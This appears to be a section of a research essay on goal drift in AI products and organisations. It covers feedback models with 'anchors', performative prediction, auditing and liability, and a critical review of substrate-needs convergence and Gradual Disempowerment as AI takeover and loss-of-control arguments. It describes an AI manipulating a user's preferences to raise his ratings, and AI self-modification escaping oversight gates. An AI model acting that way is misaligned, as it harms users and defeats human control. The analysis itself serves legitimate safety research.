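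If the app has roughly caught up with the target, *x* and *r* are about equal. Each round, side effects then add *g* × *r* to the target's distance, and the anchor removes *a* × *r*. For small positive values, drift dies out only if *a* is larger than *g*. The quality of the engineering, *k*, affects the speed of the drift but not whether it dies out. With *a* = 0.15, drift shrinks by about 4 per cent a round, and by round 10 the app's distance is 0.13 instead of 0.29.

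### When error reduction is enough

Removing errors is enough on its own if the system's effects never change what the designer wants, because *g* is then zero and the target does not move. Fixing a bug that makes the sleep app crash is probably such a case. Removing errors may also be enough for a product with a short life, since after ten rounds the app without an anchor is still much closer to its purpose than it was at the start.

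A negative *g* represents the CFC case, in which harm pushed the designer's target back toward the original purpose. If *g* is −0.1 and there is no anchor, the system overshoots a little, becoming more cautious than its purpose required, and both distances then shrink toward zero. DuPont's *g* was not constant, though, since evidence of harm changed the company's target very little until common rules seemed likely.

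The model is linear, so drift in it can grow forever, but real effects level off. For example, nobody can listen to rain for more than 24 hours a day. Suppose the pull of side effects is *gx*/(1 + *x*) instead of *gx*, which is about the same when *x* is small but never exceeds *g*. If *g* is still 0.1, an anchor of 0.05 holds the target at a distance of 1, and an anchor of 0.09 holds it at about 0.11. This version is more encouraging than the linear one because an anchor that is slightly too weak does nearly as well as one that is strong enough.

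A more serious limit is that nobody has measured *g* for any real product, or shown how to put distance from a purpose on a single scale. The results depend heavily on *g*. If it were 0.001, the app would need more than 6,000 rounds to get back to where it started, and no company would have reason to worry. To support a general claim that advanced AI must drift, like the one in substrate-needs convergence, someone would have to show that no achievable anchor could keep up with *g*.

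### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have studied a related kind of feedback more rigorously. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the previous model helped to create.

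Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to it. Each time the bank retrains, it chooses the settings with the lowest average error on the data that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. In symbols, with ℓ as the measure of error:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(data; θ) over D(θ_stable)

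Their main result is that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change, γ measures how strongly the error measure curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. If ε is too large, retraining can fail to settle.

They also show that a stable model need not be the best one, using a coin whose behaviour depends on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent sees 70 per cent heads and makes that the next forecast. The coin then lands heads 74 per cent of the time, then 74.8, and the forecasts settle at 75. But a forecast of about 83 per cent would have a slightly lower average squared error, because the coin would then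 land heads about 77 per cent of the time and be easier to predict.

A forecaster who reaches 75 per cent has no error left to correct by retraining, and may never ask whether it was a good idea to influence the coin. That resembles round 4 of the sleep app, but in target drift the designer changes the measure of success, which in performative prediction stays fixed while the data change. Facebook's software was making performative predictions when it learned which posts would draw comments. The theory of performative prediction doesn't cover Zuckerberg's refusal to sacrifice MSI, because that concerned what Facebook should try to achieve.

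The likeness to anchors is closer in recent work. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. People watch good videos for longer, but they also watch whatever the platform promotes because of its own predictions. If *b* is the strength of that feedback, and the platform adds a penalty δ for large predictions, the next prediction in the simplest case is:

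(quality + *b* × previous prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

The predictions settle only if the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ. With *b* = 2 and no penalty, they grow without limit. With the same *b* and a penalty of δ = 4, they settle at a third of each video's true quality, which still puts the videos in the right order. If we write *b* as 1 + *g*, the condition for predictions to settle under positive feedback becomes δ > *g*, which has the same form as *a* > *g*.

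The penalty is only partly an anchor, because it pulls predictions toward zero instead of toward anyone's original purpose. It also helps only if quality has some effect that doesn't depend on the platform. If the feedback is stronger for some videos than others, even their order can come out wrong. Someone also has to want to use the penalty, and the 2026 review *When Predictions Shape Reality* explains why a company might not. Firms with what researchers call "performative power" can steer people toward outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

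Hardt also shows that, in the simplest version of his model, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. A similar method might one day give a value for *g*. The method needs further assumptions if the surroundings are also changing for other reasons, as OpenAI's were when Google was gaining users.

### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, deal with changing preferences directly. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system takes actions, the actions change the state of the world, and a single reward function scores each step. In their version the reward function depends on θ, which now stands for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

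probability of (next state, next θ), given (current state, current θ, action)

In one example of a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, where the reward function can change, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100. Seeing the material turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further showing +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

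Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, unless he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned those preferences. In that case, the system would act to keep him believing in them. Asking him again later might not help, because he would probably request more of the same. This is one reason to doubt that regular user feedback can keep a chatbot from encouraging dependence.

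Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found flaws in all of them. Some encourage unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system can do almost nothing. One of their own proposals would allow a plan only if every possible version of the person rated it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing, and in Bob's case the only plan that meets this condition is to do nothing.

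The same difficulty arises if a company replaces Bob. The endorsement test resolves it by relying on what the original designers would judge if they were fully informed. That makes them a "privileged" judge in the terms of Carroll and colleagues, whose objection applies here: choosing the judge is a moral decision that the mathematics cannot make. Giving the original designers later knowledge at least reduces the risk of locking in their early mistakes.

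Their framework still differs from target drift in one respect. They study AI systems whose training rewards them for changing people, but ChatGPT could change OpenAI's plans even if its training never rewarded it for doing so.

Most later work in this area is also about users and society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* observes that alignment methods can treat either a set of values or a user's inferred preferences as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers instead govern how AI changes people's preferences over time, for example by limiting manipulation and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. Applied to designers, this would mean asking both whether ChatGPT does what OpenAI wants and how ChatGPT is changing what OpenAI wants.

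### Anchors and how they wear down

An anchor that starts strong also needs to stay strong. In the model, an anchor of 0.15 that loses 5 per cent of its strength each round falls below 0.1 in the eighth round, and drift soon starts to grow again. Real anchors can weaken for the same reasons that targets drift.

Outside review works mainly by correcting the designer's beliefs, and there is good evidence that reviewers' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, shows that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives to reward accuracy. The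 auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller in AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke against a legal limit.

Reviewers can lose their independence gradually. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Barkett and colleagues describe how decades of mostly successful cooperation had replaced independent checking, and how the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. Past success weakened the review, much as safe landings had made NASA less cautious.

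Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial ties, that companies be barred from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, wait before starting the new job. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Even with these protections, they warn, audits could become a checkbox exercise. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

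Drift creates another problem for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against its own stated policies, along with regulations and good industry practice. If the company loosens its policy, an auditor who relies on the new version may find nothing wrong. To act as an anchor, the auditor would also need to compare each policy with earlier versions and report what the company had given up.

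Written reasons would make that comparison easier. Before changing a goal, a company could record the old goal, the new one, the evidence for the change and what would lead it to restore the old goal. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release the product. They also recommend asking staff before each release to describe a plausible series of decisions that could end in disaster.

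A dated record would help separate learning from drift. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a learning company would revise its policies when it gets new safety information, while a drifting one would loosen them after competitive events. The test will be hard to apply in AI, because competitors release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. Anthropic's February 2026 revision would give a mixed result, since the company cited unreliable safety tests as well as its competitors.

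Requiring written reasons becomes less effective once writing them is routine. NASA recorded its waivers for the O-rings and kept launching. Who bears the burden of proof matters more. When a company releases a product in stages, Barkett and colleagues would require evidence of safety before each new stage, rather than let the release continue until somebody proved it dangerous. Managers under pressure will still be tempted to accept weaker evidence at each stage.

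Rules that also bind a company's rivals change its incentives, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont. But the people who write rules face pressures too. The Gramm-Rudman law, passed in the US in the 1980s, set targets for reducing the federal deficit and imposed automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes the targets as an outside standard that was supposed to resist political pressure. In 1990 Senator Rudman, who helped write the law, said that Congress might change the targets as long as it also made a major cut to the deficit.

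Companies can also weaken rules by helping to write them. Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations with the most to gain from weak AI standards have the most influence over what those standards require. If shared rules work well, they can hold a whole industry to a mistaken goal. A treaty therefore needs a way to be amended, as the Montreal Protocol was when governments extended it to HFCs, but any amendment procedure gives companies another chance to weaken the treaty.

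Liability makes a company pay for harm to other people, so it can work even when nobody agrees on what the company's original purpose was. But it is slow, and a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business. An insurer that covers damage from AI has a reason to demand better safeguards, but the insurance also leaves the company with less to lose. If insurers exclude AI, the company may be unable to pay its victims. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. They also propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, but warn that it should not leave cases where nobody is liable.

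Courts also need to connect a particular harm to a particular company. The family of someone who died after long conversations with ChatGPT can at least point to the transcripts. It would be much harder to show that Facebook's ranking made a country's politics angrier, and nobody could have traced one case of skin cancer to one can of hairspray.

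## The claim that no AI could contain such feedback

Laws, auditors and courts can correct a target that has shifted only while people decide what to build next. The theory of substrate-needs convergence (SNC) concerns an AI that repairs, improves and reproduces itself without people. According to the theory, such an AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, however well its makers had chosen its goals. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, developed the argument. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who works with him, and Petillo have explained it to others.

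A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon for computer chips or organic molecules for people. The theory is mainly about machinery that needs no people at any stage, from mining ore to assembling chips. Today's AI systems all run on hardware that people make, power and repair.

### The argument step by step

Petillo sets the argument out in nine steps, which amount to the following:

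1. Every control system has limits, because it can sense, predict and influence only part of the world.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Some of those effects will lead some of its parts to promote growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system of any kind can have.
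6. The AI as a whole is therefore increasingly directed toward growth.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines have the advantage when the two compete.
9. The AI therefore eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect.

Suppose an AI runs thousands of chip factories, and the software in one of them learns that drier air produces fewer faulty chips. That factory makes more chips, and copies of its software run on them, so the practice of drying the air spreads without anyone, including the AI, planning it. If the same thing happens with heat, chemicals and land, the planet slowly comes to suit machines. Chip-making already involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.

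Many AI safety researchers expect advanced AI to seek survival and resources because these are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. SNC adds a pressure that does not depend on the AI's plans. Petillo compares the growth-promoting parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. But a tumour weakens its host, whereas these parts might help the AI survive, giving it less reason to remove them.

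### Why the dispute comes down to premise 5

Step 5, usually called premise 5, rules out the possibility that the AI will find and remove each unwanted part. The first four steps leave that possibility open, and Petillo agrees that the conclusion fails if premise 5 is false. His critics mostly accept that an AI would make some errors, but they deny that the errors must build up until the AI loses control.

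Ellen argues for premise 5 by comparing two kinds of feedback. A control system measures its surroundings, predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with its goal, and acts, losing information at every stage. Natural selection works through every physical effect that helps a part persist or spread, whether or not anyone has measured it. A more intelligent AI would need more parts, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950.

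This makes complete control implausible, but it doesn't show that adequate control is impossible. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking each air molecule. Engineers can also limit interactions. If they divide 100 parts into ten groups of ten, the only pairs that can interact are the 450 within groups and any that the engineers link across groups.

Petillo's comparison of two physical systems makes the disagreement clearer. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its atoms, because the atoms' movements average out, but they cannot predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another, because tiny measurement errors keep growing. Premise 5 is true only if the world is more like the three bodies than the gas in the respects that matter for human survival.

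One defender of the theory has expressed the dilemma as a formula:

*y* = *xᵃ* − *xᵇ*

Here *y* is the AI's net benefit to the world, *x* is its capability, *a* is how fast its power of control grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the amount it must control grows. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, an AI with a capability of 0.5 does a little good (0.125) and one with a capability of 2 does great harm (−4). But if *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the weak AI does slight harm and the strong one does great good. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute, which is about whether *b* is larger than *a*, and nobody has measured either. In the sleep-app model, premise 5 means that no anchor could match the pull of a self-maintaining AI's side effects.

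### Could safeguards keep up?

Critics point out that engineers run very complicated systems with low failure rates. An AI could have a hundred layers of protection, each monitoring the others and replacing any that malfunctioned. If ten independent safeguards each missed 10 per cent of dangerous changes, all ten would miss the same change only once in ten billion cases.

That calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. If one dangerous change in a thousand gets past all of them in the same way, the failure rate is about one in a thousand, however many layers there are. Ellen makes a similar point about aircraft, where redundancy works because engineers know what they are protecting and the software isn't constantly changing. An AI that keeps learning may come to work in ways its safeguards were not built for.

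Defenders of SNC also cite the panel that blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, after two fatal crashes had already brought the aircraft under closer scrutiny. The accident is good evidence that many layers of checking can miss something simple. But regulators then grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, so the error did not keep compounding.

Another objection is that selection needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. An AI could protect its goals this way for a very long time.

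Ellen replies that variation has sources besides copying errors. A learning AI writes new code for itself, and error correction would preserve a harmful new habit as faithfully as a good one. Old code can also have new effects when the AI connects it to something different. This reply is strong for an AI that learns without restriction, but weaker for one that freezes its goals and tests everything it learns against them. Those tests could also be wrong.

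Some critics also doubt that selection could act on a single AI with no competitors. Defenders answer that its parts could compete with one another, as cells do in a body. When a cancer kills someone, it usually dies with them, and other people survive. A single worldwide AI would have no others to replace it, so it would have to suppress every cancer-like growth among its parts itself.

### How long would it take?

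A proof that control must eventually fail could be correct and still make little practical difference. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of permanently losing control. Given unlimited time, failure is practically certain, but the chance over the next 1,000 years is only about 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent.

Failure is not inevitable if the safeguards improve fast enough. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, a quarter of that in the second and a ninth in the third, and keeps falling in the same pattern, the total risk never exceeds about 1.6 per cent.

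The theory's defenders say that it doesn't rely on unlimited time. Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that this selection would be much faster than biological evolution because machines could reuse functions that people had already built, copy code almost instantly and manufacture new hardware in days or months, while humans take decades to grow up. These are plausible reasons to expect fast change, but the 500-year figure doesn't follow from them, and the same speed would help the AI repair itself.

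### Would an aligned AI see it coming?

An AI that cared about people could presumably understand this argument as well as its critics do. It could stop modifying itself, merge its parts into one, or leave the Earth. One critic imagines it helping humanity for 20 years and then destroying itself, so its goals would have to stay intact for only that long.

Petillo answers that shutting down might be too late for an AI already operating all over the world, because the parts hardest to shut down would survive. He also thinks an AI that limited itself would soon face rivals that didn't. To stop people from building those rivals, it would need great power, which would bring back the danger it was trying to avoid. Ellen similarly objects to the idea of machines leaving for space, since any that stayed behind would keep reproducing on Earth.

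The reply about rivals is a reasonable prediction, but it weakens the original claim. Premise 5 is supposed to apply to every type of system. If a cautious AI could stay safe until a reckless competitor overtook it, the obstacle would be competition, which a treaty might limit. The remaining argument is that any AI is either too weak to protect the world from other AIs or too powerful to control itself. That may be true, but nobody has shown that there is no safe level of power between the two.

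### Does the argument also doom humans?

Like an AI, people can't foresee all the consequences of what they do. Their inventions change their goals, and competition rewards groups that grow. Critics ask why humanity hasn't already destroyed the living world if these facts are enough to ensure that an AI would fail to contain such feedback.

Petillo answers that people depend on that world. A society that ruins its soil goes hungry, and people have learned some restraint from local collapses. Machines that need neither food nor breathable air would get no such warning. He accepts that humans may destroy themselves anyway, but says they still have the means to change course.

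This identifies a real difference between people and machines, but it also implies that a counterforce can hold back the pressure to grow. Critics ask why an AI's values and safeguards could not do the same, or why people could not build an AI that depended on them. Petillo accepts that the relative strength of these forces matters and needs rigorous investigation. Such an investigation would test premise 5, which the argument assumes.

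Birth rates have fallen in many countries even though natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, which suggests that selection does not always take effect quickly. One critic also mentions India, where religious culture has long restrained people from eating cows, an available source of food. Ellen replies that cows and people thrive in similar conditions, and that machines would have to show restraint almost without exception. Both examples cover short periods by evolutionary standards, so they are stronger evidence against a rapid and inevitable takeover than against slow drift.

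The conflict over physical conditions is also less certain than the argument requires. A cold, airless place with plenty of sunlight might suit machines better than the Earth does. Some machines might still stay, and even a small chance that they would damage the biosphere is serious, though the damage is not logically necessary.

### What anyone has proved

Petillo has said that he wants to show the theory is plausible, and that the mathematics behind premise 5 is beyond his understanding. Landry worked out his reasoning in computer programs and a precise analytical language of his own. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project led by Ellen, acknowledges that other researchers could not readily check Landry's reasoning in that form. It states that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proved uncontainability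 from sound premises.

The project set out to build a proof from a simple model, which the philosopher Anders Sandberg describes in the same document. The model represents both the AI and its control system as functions that turn strings of ones and zeros into other strings. A function is "hashier" if it mixes its input more thoroughly, so that a small change in the input affects the output in ways that are hard to trace. The aim is to find out when a control system of a given complexity can no longer keep the AI's output within a desired range. Even a successful proof would cover only the loss of control, because the project left the claim that uncontrolled machines would cause extinction for later work.

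Landry, Sandberg and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy were due to join other researchers at the University of Louisville in June 2025 to map what control can and cannot achieve, according to the event's announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*. A reading list in *Limits to Control Workshop* by HΩ, which hosted the event, listed two papers as forthcoming, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and another on a logical framework by Richard Everheart.

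Several papers from 2026 prove narrower results about self-improving AI. Two are closely related to Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property. Landry relies on the same kind of result to argue that no system could predict whether an AI will stay aligned.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that must approve or reject each change an AI proposes to itself. Ideally, the gate would approve every good change (completeness) and no bad ones (soundness). The paper proves that no gate can do both if a proposed change can depend on the gate's own decision. For example, a change might be bad if the gate approves it but good if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong.

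A gate can still be safe by approving only the changes it can prove are harmless and rejecting everything else, including many improvements. The result therefore means only that a gate cannot be safe and also approve every possible improvement, which is a weaker claim than premise 5.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will be safe after its next change. It adds that this does not imply that such systems are unsafe. This matters for SNC because an AI might keep its goals forever even if nobody could have certified in advance that it would. Landry would reply that an AI that learns is the kind of arbitrary program Rice's theorem covers. But designers do not have to accept arbitrary programs, and could limit an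 AI to changes they know how to check.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes closest to locating the boundary. It examines whether a gate can keep the total risk from all future changes within a limit while still approving useful ones. If the permitted risk falls quickly enough with each change, a gate that only classifies changes as safe or dangerous cannot do this, but one that verifies each change can, and it can keep approving useful ones at a steady rate. Although this counts against the idea that self-modification must always escape control, it does not refute premise 5, because the gate checks changes to the AI's own settings, whereas SNC also covers worn hardware, new factories and their effects on the environment.

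Selection also depends on conditions that the theory tends to assume. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their descendants deliberately, unlike the random mutations of biology, while people control a fitness function that decides which ones receive resources. In this model, fitness need not increase over time without further assumptions. If fitness has an upper limit and a second technical condition holds, the population concentrates on the fittest designs it can reach. The model leaves people in charge of resources, which SNC does not, but it shows that one cannot take the direction of selection for granted.

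Premise 5 therefore remains an assertion with some suggestive arguments behind it. No published theorem appears to prove or refute it.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a more modest argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, and people may gradually lose the power to correct them, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone.

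Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and automation later cuts that share to 10 per cent, with AI companies paying most of the rest. Officials would then risk much less revenue by neglecting the schools and health of ordinary workers, whose economic usefulness had given the government a reason to look after them. The effects could also spread to laws and the media as companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence both.

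The two arguments begin in a similar way but need different things to be true:

| Step | *Gradual Disempowerment* | SNC |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people, or on the living world, restrains harmful growth | Needed | Needed |
| AI removes that dependence | Needed | Needed |
| Competition or selection then favours whatever spends less on human needs | Needed | Needed |
| Machines maintain and reproduce themselves without people | Not needed | Needed |
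| No possible system has enough control to prevent the drift | Not needed | Needed |
| Machines and living things need incompatible conditions | Not needed | Needed |
| Outcome | A lasting loss of human influence, possibly ending in extinction | The certain end of biological life |

The weaker argument also has difficulties. Most pensioners do not work, yet they have a lot of political influence in many democracies. People could also keep their votes and property, and use AI advisers to warn them when an institution was turning against them. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether people would keep their rights for long if the state needed hardly any of them.

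David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks the problem is still open. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* quotes him as saying that no one has yet proposed an especially plausible path after AGI "in which human interests are respected". That may be because few people have worked on the question, and it is not evidence that no such path exists.

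The arguments also lead to different policies. If SNC is correct, the only safe course is never to build self-sufficient AI, and Petillo wants a permanent, enforced limit on what developers may create. If only the weaker argument is correct, governments could also try to replace the lost anchor, for example by giving everyone a share of the income from AI or by strengthening voters' control over officials.

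*Gradual Disempowerment* is easier to test as well. Researchers can already track how much of national income goes to wages, how much tax comes from labour, and whether policy still responds to voters as those shares change. They can't yet make similar measurements for SNC, because premise 5 is about machinery that does not exist.
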